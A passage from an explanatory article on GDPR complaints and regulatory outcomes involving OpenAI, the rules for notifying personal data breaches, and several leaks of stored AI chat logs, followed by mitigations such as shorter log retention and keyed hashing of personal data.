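Regulators have been slow to decide these complaints. The Austrian authority passed the first one to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI's main European establishment is there. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending at the end of 2025. According to noyb, the Irish regulator also became the lead authority for Holmen's complaint in June 2025. Jansen reports that it was still handling that case in October 2026.

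Complaints can also end without a legal ruling. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) documents one against OpenAI that reached Ireland through the Dutch regulator and was settled and withdrawn.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included breaches of the duty of accuracy, in a decision published in December 2024 (Chiara, 2025). However, a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to AI CERTs.

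### When a leak requires notification

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The company responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A supplier that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay.

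If a clinic's assistant showed one patient another patient's file, the incident would very likely fall under this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a chatbot reproducing a phone number from its training data, because the system may have worked as designed and nobody bypassed any protection. The disclosure may still violate other parts of the GDPR.

The deadline for reporting a breach runs from when the company becomes aware of it, which is another reason to take user reports seriously. If a report about a leaked patient file sits unread in a support queue for a week, a regulator may ask why the company didn't know earlier. The Decoder's *Italy fines OpenAI €15M over ChatGPT privacy concerns* reports that Italy fined the company partly because it failed to report a data breach.

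### Stored conversations can leak too

The logs a provider needs to find leaks can also leak, and they contain whole conversations rather than single answers. In October 2026, the research group Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a company that gives customers access to models from several providers, had left 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible storage area. Tech Times' *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the files totaled 22.72 terabytes and included more than 144,000 chat logs.

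The logs contained requests, answers and timestamps. Some also included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. Other logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers may not have known that 302.ai was involved. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed the files.

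The exposure was in 302.ai's storage and did not depend on the models producing anything wrong, so no generation-time control could have prevented it. It does not imply a breach at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the other companies whose models 302.ai offers. A customer who carefully checks a model provider's storage rules can therefore still have data exposed by an intermediary.

Similar mistakes have exposed far more conversations. A badly configured database let a security researcher access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. In another case, anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations with AI toys made by Bondu. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) puts the number of exposed chat logs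 at more than 50,000.

Deleting conversation logs sooner limits the damage if they leak. A service with a million conversations a day holds 30 million if it keeps them for 30 days, and 7 million if it keeps them for a week. But shorter storage also makes slow attacks harder to detect. An attacker who sends one suspicious request every ten days leaves about three in a 30-day log and never more than one in a 7-day log. Moving the logs to the customer's own cloud account keeps them away from the provider's staff, though the customer can misconfigure its storage, as 302.ai apparently did.

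A service can also remove personal data from its logs before storing them. To keep the logs searchable, the software can replace each phone number with a keyed hash, a code calculated from the number and a secret key. When Marta reports her number, the provider calculates its code and searches for that. A thief who steals the logs without the key cannot recover the numbers by trying every possible number, which would be easy with an ordinary hash. The method protects only the data that a detector finds, so a home address that the detector misses stays in the log as plain text.
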